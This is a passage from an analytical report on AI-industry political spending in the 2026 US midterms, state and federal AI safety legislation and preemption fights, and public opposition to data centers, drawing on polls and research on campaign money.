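Fairshake said it won about 92 percent of its races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake also failed to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, although the industry spent $64 million against him.

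Public First's lower score is no better as a measure. By July it had backed candidates in 11 races and only Bores had lost, according to a CNBC report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Several Republicans it backed then lost in November, including Rhett Marques of Alabama, whom the network had spent $960,000 to help in his primary. Whether that spending counts as a success depends on which election is tallied. The industry's losses also do not prove that its money repelled voters, because the president's party usually does badly in midterm elections and much of the industry's money in close races backed Republicans.

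### What research can isolate

Donors prefer likely winners and close races, so a simple comparison of spending and results is misleading. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) partly avoided this problem by studying congressional races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' talents stayed roughly the same while their budgets changed, and he found that spending had a very small effect on the vote.

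Experiments offer stronger evidence. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choices in general elections was zero, but they found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Most of the experiments tested mail, telephone calls or visits, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of a huge television campaign.

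This supports the AI groups' decision to concentrate on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's primary spending at $27.4 million. In North Carolina, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a primary challenge in March. Even a small effect from that spending could have decided the race, though nobody can show that it did.

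Research suggests that money buys legislators' attention more reliably than their votes. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or an effect in the opposite direction from the one expected. But in an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

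Karam Kang (2016) estimated in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly, yet earned companies an average return of more than 130 percent. Such a small change can be this profitable because so much money can depend on a law, as with the five firms in Olson's problem.

None of these studies measured what the threat of a super PAC attack does to a legislator, which is the effect Fairshake's imitators most wanted.

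### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Companies also lobby when no election is near. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, WYSU reports, nearly as much as Leading the Future spent on the whole election. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which asks for stricter rules, more than quadrupled its spending from a year earlier to $1.56 million, while its rival OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $1.02 million.

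In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted €151 million a year in spending by digital companies on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million two years earlier. AI's share of that total is unknown. Companies can't buy American-style election campaigns in most of Europe, so lobbying matters more there. Culpepper's theory suggests that lobbying works best on technical details that voters ignore.

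### What the money did to legislators

A super PAC's threat can work without changing any election result. Suppose 20 of 100 legislators would sponsor a strict AI bill, and the super PAC's attack on one colleague persuades 10 of them to drop it. If all 100 hold safe seats, the same people return to office and the super PAC's win rate doesn't change, but the bill has lost half its sponsors. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to compare legislators who feared a primary challenge with similar legislators who didn't, both before and after the attack.

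The public evidence that election money makes politicians obey donors is mixed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 of support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm and afterwards stressed American innovation and competitiveness, as the group would want. He may have held these views already, since super PACs look for candidates who agree with them. Byron Donalds, whom the network helped to become governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how Doug Fiefia of Utah resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his state senate race.

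Politicians have also begun to attack the spending. In November the Democratic National Committee decided that candidates who want to join its 2028 presidential primary debates must agree to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups. The committee can't stop the groups from buying these advertisements. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending, and the exit polls gave them some reason to do so.

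AI money probably changed few election results in November, though it may have changed one or two primaries. Its effect on legislators is harder to judge, but so far they show little sign of fearing it as they feared Fairshake after 2024. Even Fairshake's influence had limits. In September 2026 the Senate refused to advance the Clarity Act, the crypto industry's main bill.

Leading the Future could help block a strict federal law without winning many races. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 friendly or nervous senators are enough to stop one, while Public First needs 60 senators, a majority of the House and usually the president to pass one. But the national framework that Leading the Future wants would also need 60 Senate votes, and a deadlock in Congress leaves the states free to act.

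## What has the conflict done to American AI law?

Congress has passed very little law on AI, so most of the existing rules come from the states. Opponents have persuaded governors and legislators to remove the strictest duties from several state bills. They have also tried to take away the states' power to regulate AI altogether, but by December 2026 no statute had done so.

### California's two bills

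California state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have been the first American law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to secure such a model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety plan before training began. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

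Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He also argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous (quoted in The Hill). That is a better reason to widen the bill than to reject it. But Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, and he appointed a group of experts to provide that evidence.

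Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed the experts' report and relied mainly on disclosure. The state senate passed an early version 37–0. In July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed to strengthen it, partly by requiring annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The audit requirement was gone by September, and a second analysis by the same committee lists its removal among 13 changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and the attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered company.

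A lack of evidence can't explain why the audits were dropped. The experts' report had called independent risk assessment "essential", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

A less obvious change may matter more than the smaller penalty. In the July version, a developer had to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In the law Newsom signed, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy agency copied a model, the company would probably have no duty under this law to tell the state until someone was killed or hurt, and by then nobody could get the copies back.

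SB 53 still gives the state some power over developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Most of the leading companies had already published such plans voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in the law, but they could abandon them without penalty. A company can still weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

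### New York's compromise

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in 2025. It included a ban on unreasonably risky releases much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's text with that of California's weaker law. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors first refused, then negotiated some of their provisions back in. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

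The table draws on the two California texts and on *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act, earlier versions | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ban on unreasonably risky releases** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Yearly outside audit** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
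| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Specific protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | Yes | No |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

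The difference in penalties between SB 1047 and SB 53 grows with the size of the model. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing and then broke SB 1047 in a way that hurt someone, the state could have sought up to $100 million for a first violation. Under SB 53 it can seek $1 million.

New York went further than California in some respects. It kept the shorter reporting deadline and created an office that can write further reporting rules and charge developers for its costs. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". But New York adopted California's revenue threshold in place of one based on spending, so a start-up with billions in investment and little revenue may escape the strictest duties. The law takes effect in January 2027.

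### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado's 2024 act dealt with a different danger, discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It required companies that made or used such software to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it through without finding out whether existing laws left a gap. Polis signed it "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect.

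Legislators postponed the act and then replaced it in May 2026. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the annual impact assessments. It also largely exempts health-care organizations covered by federal privacy law (Holland & Knight, 2026). Companies must still tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain it, and the person can ask to correct false data and have a human reconsider (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company may get 60 days to fix a violation.

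The old act would have required a bank to check whether its software unfairly rejected applicants from certain neighborhoods, even before anyone complained. The new act lets each rejected applicant ask for an explanation and a human review, but an applicant who sees only her own file can't tell that the software is also rejecting her neighbors. The privacy group EPIC criticized the legislature for removing "many important safety and testing requirements".

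Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original act, and Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but the effort to change the act began before them. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and the working group that drafted the replacement began in October 2025. The legislature adopted the group's proposal almost word for word, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) recounts.

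In Utah, federal pressure probably mattered more. HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, resembled California's law in requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It also required child-protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate. Large developers already had to do much of what the bill required in California, so complying in Utah would have cost them little extra. The White House seems to have objected mainly to another state making such rules.

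Connecticut is a counterexample, because its governor signed SB 5, a broad AI bill that CCIA had asked him to veto. CCIA's letter warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reports.

The final laws in California and New York kept disclosure duties but dropped those that could block a model's release. Disclosure adds little work for a company that already publishes most of the information. A ban on "unreasonable" risk is harder to accept because the company can't know beforehand what a court will consider unreasonable. Sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, so some of the lost duties may have been bargaining chips. Comparing a first draft with the final law can therefore exaggerate what opponents won.

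### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can expressly preempt state laws by stating in a federal law which ones it displaces. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, for example when a company cannot obey both. A president cannot preempt a state law by order alone.

Federal preemption can set a ceiling or a floor for state laws. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days, a ceiling would displace both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. A floor would displace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, so New York's deadline would survive and California's would not. A moratorium, by contrast, can stop states from acting without setting any federal rule.

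Mokyr's point that changing the decision rules affects every later decision helps explain why companies care so much about preemption. Defeating a bill in one state leaves the other 49 free to pass similar bills, whereas federal preemption would limit all the states at once.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

The ten-year moratorium of 2025 was part of a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The House passed a version containing the moratorium, but on July 1 senators voted 99–1 to remove it. They were less united than that margin suggests. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, and even Ted Cruz, its leading advocate in the Senate, voted for removal.

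After Republicans failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objected to "50 different regulatory regimes" and claimed that Colorado's act might force models to produce false results. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and deny the states that had them part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.

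The order attempts to strip the states of their power to decide, which is one of the five marks of bitterness. But its instructions apply only as far as existing law allows, and it calls for Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order also annoyed some of Trump's own supporters.

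In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that the December order had called for. The order's theory was that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful outputs forces the model's developer to deceive customers, and so conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The proposal treated a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicted with federal regulation, though Colorado had by then repealed the duty in question.

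Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the FTC can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that the order and the framework repeal nothing. The FTC's theory is more debatable because federal law can preempt state law by implication. Courts would decide whether it does. Meanwhile, the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant can discourage a legislature even if the federal government would lose in court.

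### A bargain in the House

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most serious attempt at a statute, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left them free to regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

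In return, the draft would have imposed duties that California and New York had dropped. Large developers would have had to hire licensed outside auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems. A violation could have cost up to $1 million a day. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two business software and technology trade groups supported the draft. Industry groups may therefore accept a duty from Congress that companies resist in a state, if it comes with preemption.

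Unions, consumer groups and AI safety groups objected to the freeze. House Democrats who led their party's commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They feared that companies would use it in court to challenge laws it was supposed to spare. The line between development and use is hard to draw. If a state lets employers use only hiring software whose maker has tested it for bias, an employer would call that a rule about use, but the maker might call it a rule about development.

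Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would still allow general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors.

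On November 19, two weeks after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released an outline that turned this ban into floor preemption. She was also adding audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

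### One rulebook or many

Differing state laws burden the companies that must find out which ones apply to them. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

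The patchwork of state frontier safety laws has so far been a modest burden. Cooley's lawyers think a company could meet the California and New York laws with a single compliance program that allows for their differences. The December order stresses the burden on start-ups, but both laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which cover many kinds of business that use AI to make decisions.

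A better argument for national rules is that one state's law can affect people in other states who had no vote on it. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so if one large state banned a model's release, the developer might hold it back from the whole country. This is a good objection to letting each state decide which models are too dangerous, but a weak objection to a state requiring developers to publish a safety plan.

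California accepted the case for uniform rules within its own borders. SB 53 prevents local governments from regulating frontier models, one of the concessions to the bill's opponents. But SB 53 also set statewide rules, whereas the ten-year moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating a federal safety law.

The main argument against preemption is that Congress has passed nothing comparable to the state laws. Under a moratorium, people would lose their state's protection at once and get a replacement only if Congress and the president later agreed on one. A ceiling would also stop states from correcting each other's mistakes, as New York did when it kept the shorter reporting deadline. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake".

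That objection is weaker when a bill contains strong rules of its own. A Californian might have been safer under the June draft, with its audits, than under SB 53. But the draft's audit requirement and preemption would have expired after three years, so both sides would have had to fight again.

Floor preemption protects stricter state laws but leaves many of the differences between states in place. Someone must also decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required audits and reports within 15 days, while a state required no audits but wanted reports within 72 hours. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might find the federal one stricter and strike down the state's deadline. If it compared them clause by clause, companies would have to meet the stricter version of each duty.

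### Control without a new statute

The Trump administration fought state control of AI while creating some federal control. In early June 2026, the president signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic on June 12 that made the company withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the arrangement as licensing in practice.

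Federal officials ended up with the power to stop a release, which Newsom had vetoed and Hochul had negotiated away. Under either state bill, a developer could have contested in court whether a risk was unreasonable. The export controls relied on general powers over trade in sensitive technology, and Congress never voted on whether to use them this way. In early November, the administration was still refusing to disclose information about its review framework, according to The Information.

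There is a case for acting this way, because officials may have only days to respond to a dangerous model and Congress needs years to pass a law. Security is also a more natural job for the federal government than for a state such as Utah. But without published standards, other developers can't tell what would get their own models withdrawn, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. The Defense Department had already clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI. The models returned after Anthropic added safeguards, which suggests that safety was the reason for the withdrawal, but the public has no good way to rule out that officials were acting on a grudge.

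### The law that almost everyone supported

Congress can agree on AI when the question is narrow enough. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it without objection and the House by 409–2.

The act was easy to support for several reasons. Legislators could meet the victims, many of whom were teenage girls. The act punishes the person who publishes an image and puts duties on websites, but it does not tell developers how to build or test a model. Major technology companies supported it, since few respectable businesses depend on such images. It has no clause overriding state laws, so state officials did not have to defend their authority. Civil-liberties groups warned that people could abuse the removal process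 to suppress lawful speech, but they had few allies in Congress.

A frontier safety law lacks most of these advantages. The victims it would protect are hypothetical, its costs fall on a few rich companies, and it raises the question of which government should be in charge.

### The next Congress

In January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with them, and a new cross-party caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen House members. But most bills will need four Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

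A Democratic Congress can therefore easily block the preemption the White House wants, but it can't enact Trahan's version without Republican help. Democrats also disagree about who should lead on AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take power from their own committees.

The states face fewer obstacles. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. But Trump's task force can still sue over the laws these states pass, and his agencies can threaten their grants.

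## When does public unease turn into votes against a technology?

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before they voted on anything related to it. People can hold an opinion for years without letting it affect their vote, so opinion polls predict elections poorly unless another poll measures salience, the weight voters give the issue. For much of 2026, most Americans were concerned about AI but gave it little weight when voting. They gave it more weight when the issue was data centers, the large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models.

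### Worried, but voting on other things

Pew Research Center surveyed American adults on February 17–23 and found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Seven months later, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults much the same question, and 64 percent chose "too quickly", with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

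Opinion about the pace of AI had therefore hardly changed, but AI had become more important to voters. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), written for the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than twice the share in December. Even if all of them wanted AI to slow down, they would be only a quarter of the people who thought it was moving too fast. Jobs and the cost of living still ranked far higher.

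The parties gave voters worried about AI little reason to prefer one over the other. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

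### Why a building is different

People can refuse a data center because it has an address, those who would live beside it can find one another, and it usually needs a permit from a local body that they elect. A new AI model can be released without approval from anyone in Theusch's town.

Opposing a single building can also be worth far more to a person than supporting a national rule, which by Olson's arithmetic returned a hundredth of a cent on a $20 contribution. Suppose a homeowner expects a data center next door to take $50,000 off the value of her house. If knocking on doors in a small town raises the chance of a refusal by one percentage point, her effort is worth $500 to her. A man across town who expects to pay $5 a month more for electricity would save $600 over ten years if the data center were refused, so the same effort is worth only $6 to him. He will probably stay at home,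 but he may sign her petition and vote. A few residents with as much at stake as she has are enough to organize many others like him.

A local ballot measure also lets people vote on a data center separately from every other issue. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In a town with a measure on the ballot, they could vote against the data center and still vote for Republican candidates.

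Some opponents of data centers like AI. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 percent wanted a pause. Yet only 29 percent would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose one. Opponents who like AI may vote against a data center, as they might against a landfill, because they don't want to live near it.

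Dislike of industrial neighbors can't fully explain opposition to data centers. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) cites a December 2025 poll in which Americans said they would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than a data center. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

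The opposition grew quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025, 44 percent of Americans would have welcomed a data center nearby. By the following May, 71 percent opposed building them locally, according to a Gallup poll cited in Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). The questions differed, so the actual change may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest, but Navigator also found that local opposition had jumped since December. Truthout reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the midterms.

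### Forty-one local measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. They favored new limits in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers list up to 45 measures, and the definition of a data center measure is loose. The 41 in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) include a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

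The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes. The examples below also draw on Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

| Place | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Urbana, Ohio** | Outright ban | Passed with 76 percent |
| **Hubbard, Ohio** | Outright ban | Passed with 77 percent |
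| **Edgewater, Florida** | Ban on new data centers | Passed with 77 percent |
| **Alhambra, California** | Ban on new data centers | Passed with 82 percent |
| **A community in Kansas** | Ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day | Passed |
| **A community in Maine** | 180-day moratorium | Passed |
| **Harwood, North Dakota** | Public hearings before approval of large industrial projects | Rejected |

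Many measures were narrower than a ban. The most common kind, especially in the Midwest, capped a data center's demand for electricity, typically at 25 megawatts. Voters in Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, rejected an extra procedure, which didn't necessarily mean they supported a data center.

Some measures also changed who decides. Several require officials to get voters' approval before they allow a project, and only another public vote can reverse the Kansas ban. In Mokyr's terms, these towns gave more weight to the popular vote and less to the authorized body. That is a mild case of the third mark of bitterness, an attempt to take away a body's power to decide. The results were too lopsided to count as close.

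Forty wins out of 41 overstate how uniform the opposition is, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), an October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities and 57 percent supported legal restrictions. The bans in Urbana and Hubbard did about 20 points better than that, though 57 percent would still be enough to win most of these votes.

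The industry's money did not help much. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to favor a high figure, but the results would be striking even if the advantage were much smaller, since food companies defeated California's measure on GM labels with an advantage far below 100 to 1. The food companies could warn shoppers that labels would raise prices, whereas the argument about prices favored the opponents of data centers.

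### Bills, water and distrust

In an August survey of 1,000 adults reported in The Conversation, 65 percent opposed a data center in their community, as did 52 percent of Republicans. When asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned environmental harm, including the loss of water, 15 percent mentioned quality of life, such as noise, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

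Electricity bills look much more important when pollsters give people a list of concerns to choose from. In a Politico poll from early 2026, 29 percent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent chose blackouts and 21 percent chose job losses, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. People may choose something from a list that they would not have raised themselves, so neither ranking is definitive. But both suggest that practical grievances did more than fear of the technology to turn people against the buildings.

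Land is another grievance, and several measures dealt with the size of facilities or the loss of farmland and open space. Capital B traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. An organizer in Florida argues that companies choose Black and marginalized communities for their projects. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from trucks and warehouses, nearly 80 percent of voters chose to restrict data centers.

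### What moves opinion

The Politico poll also found that 37 percent would support a new data center in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data center added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. Because the first $5 reduced support more than the next $45 did, many people seem to object to paying anything at all for a technology company's building. A promise to keep the increase small may therefore not win them back, but a promise that the company will pay for its own power supply might do better. However, the question did not mention any benefits of the data center, which a real campaign would.

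Party leaders seem to have less influence over opinion on local data centers than on AI nationally. Trump said communities that rejected data centers would end up "backwards and poor", but in CNBC's October poll only 24 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters would support one near their home. Republicans may have moved toward him on the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC put the figures at 54 and 76 percent, and the gap between the parties had grown from 5 points to 22.

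Part of that change may come from differences between the two pollsters. To measure Trump's influence properly, a researcher would have to tell a random half of the respondents where he stands and compare their answers with the other half's. The same method could show whether a warning about jobs or safety raises support for regulation, which these polls cannot do. A voter who calls job losses her main worry may want retraining, slower technological change or nothing from the government at all.

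### Did AI decide the midterms?

After the election, many campaigners credited the issue of AI and data centers with the Democrats' victory. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called it a "major" factor. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

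The two-thirds figure may be slightly high. In CNN's final data, 65 percent of people who voted for Democratic House candidates thought AI would mostly hurt society. For all voters to reach two-thirds, Republican voters would have had to be more pessimistic about AI than Democratic ones, and other polls suggest the opposite. Either way, a majority of voters were pessimistic.

The 56 percent who called the issue crucial or major are harder to interpret. Accounts differ on whether the question covered data centers alone or AI and data centers together. A voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction could both have answered "crucial", though they want different things from Congress. Voters could also name as many factors as they liked, and 89 percent called the cost of living crucial or major, according to Hindustan Times' *How Democrats Coalesced Around the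 Economy to Pull Off a Stunning Victory* (2026).

AI does worse when only "crucial" answers are counted. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* reports from the CNN data that fewer than three in ten Democratic House voters called data centers crucial, compared with 62 percent for government corruption and 59 percent for the cost of living. Of the same voters, 98 percent disapproved of Trump's presidency. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him, and most voters in its exit poll said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was a mistake. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that respondents to a pre-election Marquette poll in Wisconsin strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

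The survey in The Conversation offers the best evidence on the other side. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is still a correlation, because someone who had already chosen a Democrat may have picked up the candidate's view of data centers from his advertisements.

A few races were close enough for data centers to have decided them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50 percent to 45.1 percent. If one voter in 40 switched from Husted to Brown because of data centers, the issue decided the race. That is plausible, but any other issue that moved as many voters would also have decided it. Nationally, the Democrats won by too much, and in too many kinds of places, for data centers to be the main explanation.

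Data centers are also partly a cost-of-living issue, since many people disliked them for raising their bills. That may explain why Democrats did better on data centers than on AI. They led by 21 points on data centers among battleground voters in an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power, described in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Their lead on AI in the AP-NORC poll was only two points.

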